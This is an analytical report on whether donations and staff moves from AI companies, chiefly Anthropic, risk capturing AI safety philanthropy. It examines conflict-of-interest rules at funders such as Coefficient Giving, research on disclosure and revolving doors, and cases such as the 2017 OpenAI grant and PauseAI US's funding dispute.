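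This argument assumes that company staff will give in broadly similar ways, which the author acknowledges they may not. Anthropic employs thousands of people, some of whom may dislike its policies or give to groups that want to stop it. Berger told Smith that the company's donors are just a bunch of individuals and that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The author replies that the argument holds as long as staff agree enough to shift the total, and that people with the same employer, friends, advisers and financial interest will probably agree that much.

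Early political donations do little to show who is right. Anthropic employees have given $401,250 to campaigns for four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who favour AI safety regulation. These donations show that some staff will support regulation of their own industry, but not that they will support something their employer opposes, because Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group that backs such candidates.

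### When funding becomes capture

The essay treats the step from many individual preferences to capture as the weakest part of the argument, since a community can fund what it believes in without capturing anything. Its test for capture is whether funding weakens a recipient's ability to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if the recipient has no such findings now. If a drug company pays for the institute that evaluates its drugs, that is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute may one day need to report that a drug doesn't work.

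Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition for government regulation, in which capture requires both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public interest. By an equivalent standard, nobody has shown that AI companies have captured safety philanthropy. The essay's test would detect capture earlier, before a watchdog had suppressed anything, but it relies on an ability that is hard to observe until it is needed. The author also argues that a captured community would reply that its most powerful members can be trusted, which makes the claim of capture harder to refute.

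Outsiders can still partly judge a group's independence by how much income it would lose if it offended its main donor, and how long it could survive on its reserves. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a newsletter article based partly on tax filings. Coefficient then gave it $36 million in November 2025. There is no evidence that Redwood has softened a finding to please anyone, but few organisations with finances like these could comfortably fall out with their largest funder.

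What groups publish is also evidence. The same newsletter describes SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and later to the equivalent of 1.7. By the essay's own test, this counts against capture. The case is not a very demanding one, because Anthropic still ranked first and a slightly lower score does it little harm. Publishing a finding that could delay a new model would be stronger evidence of independence.

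The essay is mainly about money, but people could also carry a company's influence into a funder in several ways. There is little measurement of this influence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles but did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The possible mechanisms do at least predict different outcomes.

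### Hope of a future job

A grantmaker who might like to work at an AI company has a reason not to annoy it. This is true even without a job offer, because the grantmaker can see that the company is hiring.

Some of the best evidence for this effect comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to work for firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, by the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications almost at random, so the examiners were not simply choosing stronger ones. They were also lenient towards other firms they might have joined, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker applications.

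If the same thing happens in philanthropy, the bias should appear before a grantmaker leaves and favour every company they might join. It should also shrink when the companies stop hiring. A researcher could compare the grants that departing staff recommended in their last two years with those recommended by colleagues who stayed, although funders don't assign requests at random and few people have left.

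The hope of being hired by a company probably influences grantmakers less than it influences patent examiners. An examiner can give a firm a patent, but a grantmaker can usually help an AI company only indirectly, for instance by refusing to fund one of its critics, and the company may never find out. Among the documented moves, only Karnofsky's and Olsson's could have affected safety grants in this way.

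### Loyalty to former colleagues

Loyalty to former colleagues affects the staff who stay at a funder. A grantmaker assessing a proposal for a critical report on Anthropic may ring a former colleague whose work the report would criticise, and may trust that person's opinion more than the applicant's. Wei and colleagues list a similar effect among officials, who may be more likely to adopt positions that people in their social networks put forward.

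This kind of bias should depend on personal ties. Grantmakers with friends at Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind would give only Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, and their goodwill would move with a friend who changed companies. The bias should begin when a colleague leaves the funder for a company, and fade as the people who knew that colleague leave the funder too. Grantmakers with no friends at the company should not have this bias.

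Knowing people at a company doesn't always produce goodwill. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they left partly because they disapproved of its priorities.

### Views shaped by the workplace

People at an AI company hear its reasoning every day from colleagues they respect, and they may sincerely come to share it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak calls the equivalent process among regulators "cultural capture" and describes how American banking agencies spent most of two decades doing what the banks wanted. In 2003, one agency received more than 2,700 comments on a plan to exempt national banks from more state laws. Most of the individually written letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept its central provisions.

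Kwak thinks that self-interest explains only part of this and that the industry also convinced regulators that deregulation was good for the public. He quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who wrote that officials absorb an industry's view of reality "as if by osmosis".

Views that people absorb at work probably change gradually and outlast the job. A former employee who had sold every share would still bring those views to a new post at a funder. Such a grantmaker might favour safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down, even when a stranger proposes them, and regard a campaign to halt AI development as naive.

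Karnofsky's reduced emphasis on companies pausing alone may or may not be an example. The essay's author accepts that absorbing an employer's views feels like learning to the person doing it, and that the two are hard to tell apart. One way to separate them would be to track people who held similar views in the same year, some of whom then joined companies and some of whom didn't. If both groups changed their minds in the same direction, the workplace would be a poor explanation for the change.

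Nobody appears to have isolated this effect for AI safety, and the evidence is thin even for banking. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that he could not isolate it there, because regulatory decisions have too many causes and data on regulators' social lives are hard to find.

### Like-minded people before anyone moves

It is also possible that nobody's views change, because the people who apply to Anthropic already think that building powerful AI is a reasonable way to make it safe, and those who find this indefensible don't apply. A commenter on the essay suggested that this selection arguably has a bigger effect than any change of mind after joining, and the author admitted having missed it.

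If selection is the explanation, new recruits should already think like staff who have been at the company for years, and donors should support the same groups they would have supported if they had not become rich. That is a good defence of the individuals, who would only be funding what they already believed in. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, met the same problem with bank regulators and wrote that the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology.

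Industry funding can weaken a field's independence even if every researcher is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which an industry funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and does not interfere with their work. The money helps them publish and win promotion, so their approach spreads at the expense of others. The paper notes, for instance, that scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely to find links between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

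An AI company doesn't need to pick which safety researchers get funded, because its hiring has already determined who will have money to give. Someone who refused a job at Anthropic in 2021 because they thought the company should not exist has no shares to donate to groups that agree. The people who accepted may be just as sincere, but they can now fund their side on a scale the other side can't match. The capture argument is most convincing here because it holds even if everything the donors would say in their own defence is true.

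Other donors could still correct the imbalance. The essay points to government AI safety institutes and older foundations such as MacArthur and Sloan, and acknowledges that the concern could largely disappear if their funding grew fast enough. Berger is less hopeful about the institutes and told Smith that they have had trouble keeping staff. Although the OpenAI Foundation is also growing, its money would reduce the field's dependence on Anthropic but not on the industry. It is also unlikely to fund groups such as PauseAI US, which has accused Coefficient of denying it money in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

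### Predictions for 2031

The essay made three predictions for the following five years. The first was that money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. The second was that funding for organisations that had called for binding limits on the most advanced AI would grow more slowly than funding for the field as a whole. The third was that METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR raised substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. The author would accept being wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than 50% of the field's money and organisations were producing findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

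The 40% threshold measures dependence, which is necessary for this kind of capture but does not prove it. Anthropic's staff could provide half the field's money and spend much of it on the company's harshest critics. It is also possible to meet both thresholds or neither. If Anthropic shares supplied 42% of the money and sources outside the industry 53%, the first prediction would come true and so would half of the refutation. If the OpenAI Foundation became the biggest funder, neither threshold might be met even though industry money dominated the field. Anyone applying the thresholds would also have to decide how to count Good Ventures, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook but was an early investor in Anthropic.

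The other half of the author's condition for being wrong depends on governments. If an independent group published a devastating finding about Anthropic and legislators ignored it, the condition would remain unmet even though the group had kept its independence.

METR is an awkward test case because it limits its own income. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Slow growth might therefore result from these limits. That would support the worry that independent groups will fall behind, but it would not show that donors were avoiding METR because of its findings.

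The prediction about groups that favour binding limits is the most useful because it concerns which work gets money, but slow growth could have other causes, including weak proposals and American tax rules on lobbying. A better test would fix a list of such groups now, then compare the share of their donations that company staff and other donors give to them. If the shares were similar, the capture argument would be much weaker. If staff gave a smaller share, comparing recent recruits with long-serving employees would help show whether the workplace had changed their views or they had held them before joining.

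The author presents all of these as rough hypotheses and admits having no baseline figures. None of them would reveal a grantmaker going easy on a future employer or an old friend.

### Who is responsible

The essay compares the situation to "Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander's name for a trap in which people following their own incentives produce a result that none of them wants. The author concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since donors, grantmakers and nonprofit leaders all make their own choices. One commenter rejected it, arguing that Anthropic has chosen to make things worse without being forced to, and that other people should not accept incentives as an excuse. The author replied that dependence on Anthropic's money would work the same way whether the company was trapped or willing.

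The author is right about the effect, but the commenter's objection matters for deciding who should act, because if nobody chose the arrangement, people may not feel responsible for changing it. Any nonprofit can still decide whose money to take, as METR has done. In March 2026, Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all nonprofits working on AI risk, had no published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from AI company staff.

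## The case that rules can contain the conflict

Funders can also expect these conflicts and try to manage them. AI safety is a small field, and the people best able to judge a proposal for testing AI models have often worked with the applicants or at the companies that built the models. A funder that excluded everyone with such a connection would have to depend on people who knew less about the work. Open Philanthropy likewise argued in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that refusing every grant that involved a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best chances to do good.

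Funders outside AI reason similarly. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research, tells its assessors to disclose any conflict and then eliminate it or manage it properly (*Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*).

### How Coefficient Giving handles conflicts

Coefficient Giving keeps its full policy internal but publishes a summary, the *Conflict of Interest Policy*. The policy applies to all staff, with extra duties for grantmakers. Each grantmaker must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supports the grantmaker financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees, and grantmakers should add any other interest that might cause a conflict. Because the list includes friends and mentors, it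 can reveal the loyalty to former colleagues that critics worry about, which a list of shareholdings would miss.

Grantmakers must update their list of conflicts at least once a year, and Coefficient encourages them to add new ones as they arise. It promises never to hold over-disclosure against anyone, but may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue. These incentives are sensible, but the system still relies on people to report their own friendships and finances.

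The legal team reviews the lists with the organisation's leaders and, where appropriate, the grantmaker, then recommends a remedy. The mildest is to tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is for the grantmaker to recuse themselves from the investigation. Whatever the remedy, grantmakers must make sure at the start of each investigation or renewal that their manager and any other approvers know about the conflict.

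The choice of remedy depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last factor has nothing to do with how serious the conflict is. If only one employee understands a technical proposal, Coefficient has a reason to choose a mild remedy when that person's judgement counts most.

The wording has softened slightly since 2025. In the earlier summary, Open Philanthropy described a list of "material conflicts" that required grantmakers to take certain steps. In the current text, Coefficient's lawyers recommend measures, but it still refers to required steps, so the change may be only editorial.

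The current summary also adds a section on nonprofit boards. Coefficient generally discourages staff from joining boards, especially at organisations it funds or might fund, because directors owe an organisation loyalty and confidentiality. It makes exceptions but prefers that staff attend as observers or just give detailed feedback.

Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, which the summary doesn't name, or trade on important information that isn't public. Because the ban is on trading, someone who joined Coefficient with shares in a restricted company might have to keep them, and would then have a financial interest in the company for as long as the restriction lasted. Staff also need Coefficient's approval before earning outside wages or fees, so a grantmaker would need it to do paid work for an AI company.

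### A former employee assesses a grant

Suppose a grantmaker spent four years as an engineer at an AI company and left two years ago. A nonprofit that tests the company's models now asks for $3 million. Searching her list for the nonprofit's name would find nothing, so somebody has to notice that its findings could hurt her former employer. A careful grantmaker would notice, and Coefficient's rules are broad enough to require her to disclose the connection.

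If the grantmaker has sold her shares in her former employer and lost touch with her colleagues there, telling the people who approve the grant may be enough. They can read her recommendation with the connection in mind, and her knowledge of how the company tests its models may improve the assessment. If a close friend runs the team whose models the nonprofit tests, an independent reviewer would be a sensible precaution. If she still owns shares worth several years' salary, she should recuse herself. Coefficient publishes no examples of which remedies it applies to which conflicts, so its lawyers might choose differently.

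She could also be biased against the company. Someone who left angry might be too eager to fund its critics, and the same remedies would apply.

They work less well before an investigation begins. If she never rings the testing group, there is no recommendation for anyone to review.

Finding a replacement may not help much either. The independent reviewer may have worked at the same company, or may share its view of which tests are worth doing. Recusal addresses one person's ties, but not an outlook shared by most of the people who could take over. To avoid that outlook, Coefficient would need reviewers from outside the field, such as academics who have never worked in AI safety, and they would take longer to understand the proposal.

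### The same grantmaker considers a job

Now suppose she has never worked at the company. She starts investigating the nonprofit's request in February. In March a recruiter from the company writes to her, and she replies that she is interested. She has interviews in April, recommends against the grant in May and accepts a job in June.

Her recommendation may be sound, but she had a reason to want the company's good opinion when she made it. Patent examiners in a similar position seem to have favoured their future employers.

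Coefficient's list covers former employers but does not mention prospective ones. She should still disclose the job talks, because the list includes any other interest that might cause a conflict. Staff should generally report a conflict as soon as they can reasonably foresee it "concretely arising", but it isn't clear whether that is at the recruiter's message, the first interview or the offer. An annual update could miss the job talks entirely. The specific duty to tell approvers applies at the beginning of an investigation, and hers began a month before the recruiter wrote.

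She also has a good reason to keep quiet, because telling an employer about a job search can be awkward even if nothing comes of it. Coefficient lets staff take a conflict straight to the legal team without telling their manager first. That helps, but managers are supposed to know about conflicts that affect a grant investigation. A better rule might let the lawyers reassign a grant without giving a reason.

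The summary also doesn't mention any waiting period after someone leaves. Once she has started at the company, nothing in the summary would stop her from calling her old team to argue against the nonprofit's next application.

The published rules also leave out the interests of outside donors. Coefficient invites donations from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, according to Transformer. If a donor's fortune depended on an AI company, a grantmaker with no shares or friends there might still hesitate to fund the company's harshest critic. The rules concern the private interests of staff, so they might not cover this kind of pressure at all. Coefficient's internal policy or its agreements with donors may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot check.

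### How American officials handle job talks

The US government has much more detailed rules for its own employees. Under federal ethics regulations, an official is "seeking employment" as soon as they approach a company about a job, unless they only ask for an application form. Answering a recruiter with anything other than a refusal also counts, even if the answer is to put off the conversation until a project ends.

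From then on, the official must stay out of any specific matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's finances. The restriction normally ends when either side says no, or when two months pass without the company showing interest in an unsolicited application. Once the two sides are negotiating, an official who works on such a matter may be committing a crime. Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also report negotiations to their ethics office within three business days.

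Under a similar rule, the invented grantmaker would have had to consider stepping aside in March, when she answered the recruiter. But copying the federal wording might not have been enough, because a grant to a small testing group may have no direct and predictable effect on the finances of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A safety funder would need a broader rule that covered any grant to test, criticise or seek regulation of the prospective employer.

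Federal law also restricts what people do after they leave government. Former officials may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific contract, grant or investigation that they worked on substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their responsibility during their last year. Senior officials are also barred, usually for a year, from contacting their old department to seek official action for someone else. Former officials can still take a new job, and can often advise their employer behind the scenes.

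A funder could adopt much of this without controlling where anyone works. It could tell its staff not to accept lobbying from a former colleague for a year. If the rule were too strict, a grantmaker might be unable to ask that colleague whether an experiment is feasible. The funder could therefore let former staff answer technical questions but not ask for or oppose a grant.

Coefficient's published rules go further than the federal ones in at least one respect. Federal officials must generally be careful about matters involving a former employer for one year after leaving it, while Coefficient's list of former employers has no stated time limit.

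### From public to internal disclosure

Open Philanthropy used to disclose its grantmakers' relationships when it wrote about individual grants, which let readers judge for themselves how much those relationships mattered. On its page about the 2017 grant to OpenAI, for example, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

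In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. Grantmakers still had to disclose relationships internally, and decision-makers considered them before approving a grant.

Open Philanthropy said that its view of what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The change also fitted a broader move away from detailed public explanations. Open Philanthropy had stopped writing about most grants in depth by default in September 2016, as it noted in *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*.

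The privacy argument is serious. A charity worker who is dating a grantmaker may never have agreed to have the relationship published, and grantmakers may be franker with a lawyer than on a public website. But critics have pointed out that a conflict like the one in the OpenAI grant might now never become public. Outsiders would then be unable to ask whether a stricter policy would have changed the decision. Removing old disclosures is harder to justify than no longer publishing new ones, because it took away evidence about grants that Open Philanthropy had already made.

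A funder could report that an investigator had a close tie to a grantee and that someone else reviewed the grant, while protecting people's privacy by not naming the person or describing the relationship. It could also publish how many times a year it used each remedy.

GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, still names the people involved in its potential conflicts of interest, so readers can judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Its *Relationship Disclosures* page (2013), last updated in May 2025, states that Daniela Amodei sits on its board and that the heads of two charities it has funded, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, are trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees help choose Anthropic's directors, though they do not choose Amodei. She recuses herself from any decision by GiveWell's board about Shah,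 Bahl or their organisations.

The page also shows why waiting periods matter. Shah was GiveWell's managing director until April 2022, when he became chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. That August, GiveWell gave the charity $10.4 million after consulting Shah and other leaders there while investigating the grant. He took no part in GiveWell's discussions about two later grants, worth $21.7 million together. The consultation may have been useful and proper, but it took place less than a year after he left GiveWell, and a senior American official normally could not seek money from a former department that soon. People can debate the consultation because GiveWell published the dates.

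GiveWell's page discloses friendships, a shared house and a rented apartment, and some people would not take a job that required such disclosure. Most of GiveWell's grants are for health programmes in poor countries, and few of the applicants for those grants are trying to hold an AI company to account.

### Limits that grantees set

Organisations that receive grants can also protect themselves by refusing money. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. METR has since tightened its rules and now refuses donations made or directed by any employee of a frontier AI company.

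The words "at the direction of" matter because employees can also recommend grants from donor-advised funds. The rule is less clear about pooled funds, such as those of the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, which also support METR. If a company employee gave to a pool without naming a recipient, some of the money could presumably reach METR. METR also accepts a large amount of free access to the companies' models. It discloses this and promises that when it publishes an assessment of a company, it will report any conflict it can't remove.

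The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has a similar rule. It takes no corporate money from frontier AI developers and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees.

Other groups set different limits. Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, refuses money from company executives but accepts it from ordinary employees because, according to its *Donate* page, these employees strongly want their own industry regulated. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, charges companies a market rate for the work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any payment that depends on the results and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

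Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, relies more on openness. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more and its work for companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch also discloses there that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

METR and Tarbell have the clearest rules, but they give up the most money. Encode gives up less by distinguishing between executives and other staff, but this is a weaker protection at a company where some junior employees own shares worth millions. Those employees' donations do, however, help pay for a campaign to regulate their employers.

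### Luke Muehlhauser's resignation

Sometimes the simplest way to resolve a conflict is to leave one of the posts. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while working for Open Philanthropy, which funded and promoted work on AI policy. He left the board in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #69* (2024) that Anthropic said Muehlhauser wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and that Muehlhauser later explained that the seat conflicted with that work and with the funder's policy advocacy.

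Muehlhauser's resignation from Anthropic's board ended the conflict without requiring anyone to trust his judgement. Recusal would have been a poor substitute, because a director must look after the company's interests, while someone who funds AI policy may need to support a law that the company opposes. He would have had to leave the room whenever the board discussed regulation, or stop doing much of his job at Open Philanthropy.

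Mowshowitz did not think there was a conflict. He thought something might be very wrong at Anthropic if it considered advocacy for strong regulation incompatible with a seat on its board, and that the board seat was plausibly the more important of the two jobs. Muehlhauser's resignation was a loss whether or not there was a conflict, because someone who worked on AI risk gave up a vote at a leading AI company. The loss may have been small, since his seat appears to have been due to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust that July anyway.

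Coefficient's new section on board service might not cover a case like this, because it concerns nonprofits and Anthropic is a business. The general duty to report conflicts would still apply.

### Does disclosure make advice better?

Most of these rules start by requiring disclosure, and some require nothing more. Disclosing a conflict is meant to make people more cautious about the advice, and perhaps to make the adviser more careful too. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can instead make advisers less careful.

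According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, the researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators, and asked the estimators to guess the value of six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from roughly three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was too high. In one version, the estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest. In another, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed it.

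The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, while those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16. When the researchers disclosed the conflict, the average suggestion rose to $24.16. Advisers also gave private estimates and earned money for getting those right. Their advice was $3.32 above their own estimates when the conflict was undisclosed and $7.10 above when it was disclosed, so poorer judgment of the jars doesn't fully explain the higher suggestions.

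Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more after the warning, which did not offset the extra $4 that advisers had added. The estimators' average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

The researchers suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The second reason seems more relevant to a grantmaker, who might become less careful about bias after telling the approvers about an old job, and leave them to correct for it.

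The experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, which sometimes made inflated advice more accurate than honest advice. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of real houses, which participants could judge better. They also kept each adviser and estimator together for four rounds, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation.

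*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) developed this work further, and Sunita Sah repeated the main study in 2019. FORRT classes the replication as successful. Sah again found that disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice, but found little or no evidence that it made the people receiving the advice less accurate. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

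Other experiments have found that disclosure can reduce bias. It helped when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, when clients could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. A funder can provide some of these conditions. Grantmakers work with the same managers for years, and Coefficient can discipline someone who conceals a conflict.

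In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) examined another possible drawback of disclosure, using six experiments in which advisers gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They described a "disclosure penalty" for these advisers. A capable grantmaker could likewise lose colleagues' confidence by following the rules.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubted that the more encouraging results would hold outside the laboratory. In many of those experiments, they argued, advisers' lies were unrealistically obvious. Real advisers are more often biased without meaning to be, and bad advice is hard to identify even afterwards. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the objection applies well to AI safety grants, because nobody learns the true value of a rejected research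 project the way the students could learn the value of a jar.

None of these experiments tested a system like Coefficient's, in which a lawyer can respond to a disclosure by taking the grantmaker off the case. The evidence is most troubling for the mildest remedy, which is to tell the approvers and let the grantmaker continue. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people may trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to follow it. An approver might hesitate to overrule a colleague who has just admitted to a conflict, because that could look like an accusation. Cain and Banker noted that this pressure eases when people can reject advice out of the adviser's sight, so approvers should probably decide without the grantmaker in the room.

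An independent reviewer is a stronger protection, but may also change how the grantmaker behaves. In four experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that when advisers with conflicts of interest knew about a second adviser, they changed their advice and could become more biased. It would be safer for the reviewer to start from the application than from the grantmaker's draft. Recusal avoids the problem if the grantmaker also stays out of informal discussions.

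Disclosure looks more useful when people can still avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which disclosure could be beneficial if advisers could avoid conflicts of interest. A grantmaker who knew that colleagues would see a list of her investments might sell her AI shares before joining the funder, and one who had to report job talks might finish a sensitive grant before starting them. She could not similarly remove a conflict that came from a job she had already held or a close friend at the company.

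## Do the moves change which work gets funded?

A conflict of interest does little harm if the same applicants would have received the money anyway. This is impossible to check directly because nobody can observe what a funder would have decided without the conflict. The direct evidence is limited to one well-documented grant, one public accusation of favouritism and some incomplete lists of grants. There is much more research on other professions, but its findings conflict.

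### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. According to Good Ventures, OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

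Open Philanthropy said it wanted influence over OpenAI. It thought that supporting OpenAI would probably do some good in itself, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety.

It also disclosed that Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei, lived in the same house as her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky headed Open Philanthropy, and the grant put him on OpenAI's board.

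Critics objected almost at once, and the ties were only one reason. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its gain was the public backing of a major safety funder. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* remembered a more relaxed negotiation, in which Altman was inviting an ally to join and would not have minded a refusal. The discussion also includes a warning that any one director's effect is hard to establish.

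The case shows that a funder's largest decision in a field can involve a serious conflict of interest, and that disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it. It can't show that the conflict changed the decision. Plenty of people with no friends at a leading AI lab would have wanted the chance to influence it early on. The ties may even have helped, since Dario Amodei could have told the funder things about OpenAI that a stranger would have missed. The ideal comparison would be a similar lab that wanted similar support but had no personal ties to the funder, and none existed. DeepMind was the obvious candidate, but it already belonged to Google and had little need for a grant.

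What happened to OpenAI afterwards also doesn't show whether bias influenced the grant. Some people who care about AI risk now think that OpenAI has made the world more dangerous and that the grant was a mistake, but people can make good or bad grants whether or not they are biased.

The case also differs from the moves that worry critics today, in that nobody had left a funder for a company. The grant funded an AI developer, whereas critics now mostly fear that funders will withhold money from a developer's opponents.

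### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore has made that accusation most directly. She runs PauseAI US, which organises and lobbies for a global pause in developing frontier AI, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US*. She was an organiser in the effective altruism movement for a decade before leaving her job to campaign for a pause.

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a cause for advocacy. She wrote that she now knows it did this because it serves Anthropic's interests, and she accused it of lying to her. She didn't explain in the post how she knows this, what the reasons were or who gave them. Transformer reported the accusation in March 2026 without adding evidence of the motive.

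In 2023 Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, and Muehlhauser sat on the company's board. These ties show that a motive was possible, but nothing public connects either man to whatever Open Philanthropy told Elmore.

A more ordinary explanation may be American law, which bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding election campaigns and severely restricts their funding of lobbying. Elmore's *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* describes PauseAI US as a political organisation that many charitable funders exclude. The law can't explain everything, though, because Coefficient has a political arm and charities can support the group's other work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, recommended $200,000 for the group to raise public awareness and build community engagement (*PauseAI US*, 2026), nearly half of the $440,000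 annual budget Elmore had projected.

Good Ventures also avoids some causes to protect its reputation. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds can be sentient, and many think tanks outside the United States that were wary of appearing to be under American influence. A wish to protect Anthropic is unlikely to explain most of these cuts. Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant, because Good Ventures is not well placed to fund them. A refusal from Good Ventures is therefore weak evidence that Coefficient's staff think badly of a project.

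Funding a protest group carries a reputational risk. In the comments on Elmore's post, one person blamed PauseAI for a protest that interrupted a talk, then withdrew the claim after learning that a different group, Stop AI, was responsible. Elmore replied that she had removed Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal things. A cautious donor might refuse to fund PauseAI US to avoid such mix-ups, even if its own protests were lawful.

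The funder's staff may also have doubted that the campaign would work. Another commenter attributed the dispute to uncertain questions, such as how the public would react to a pause movement and how much useful safety work people can do inside the companies. Elmore replied that the disagreement was more fundamental. In her view, effective altruists assume that AI safety means staying on good terms with the companies, and they reject a pause mainly because they would lose reputation and access by supporting one.

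This is a more plausible account of industry influence than her original accusation. Grantmakers could turn down pause campaigns to keep good relations with AI companies, even if no grantmaker had worked at Anthropic or wanted to help it.

These explanations predict different patterns of refusals. A funder protecting Anthropic would turn down Anthropic's critics but might still support equally harsh critics of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A funder protecting its own reputation would avoid provocative groups whatever they thought of Anthropic. One that doubted the value of mass campaigning might refuse to fund a rally for a pause but pay a lawyer to draft a treaty establishing the same pause. In June 2026, Anthropic itself called for a coordinated pause. A funder that followed Anthropic's lead should have become more willing to support pause campaigns after that, although changes in the technology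 and public opinion could have had the same effect.

Elmore's claim about the motive remains unproven. Reputation and strategy seem likelier explanations, because they also fit other things Good Ventures has declined to fund. PauseAI US has found money elsewhere. Elmore wrote that its funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and that its income is probably more diverse than that of most charities in the movement.

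### What the lists of grants reveal

Coefficient publishes many of its grants, so anyone can look for recipients that criticise Anthropic or favour binding limits on AI, but the grant titles don't help much. Entries from around mid-2025 in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a research group, and $461,069 for Training for Good's operating costs and a fellowship in European technology policy. A reader would have to look through what each recipient's staff had published to know whether it had criticised Anthropic.

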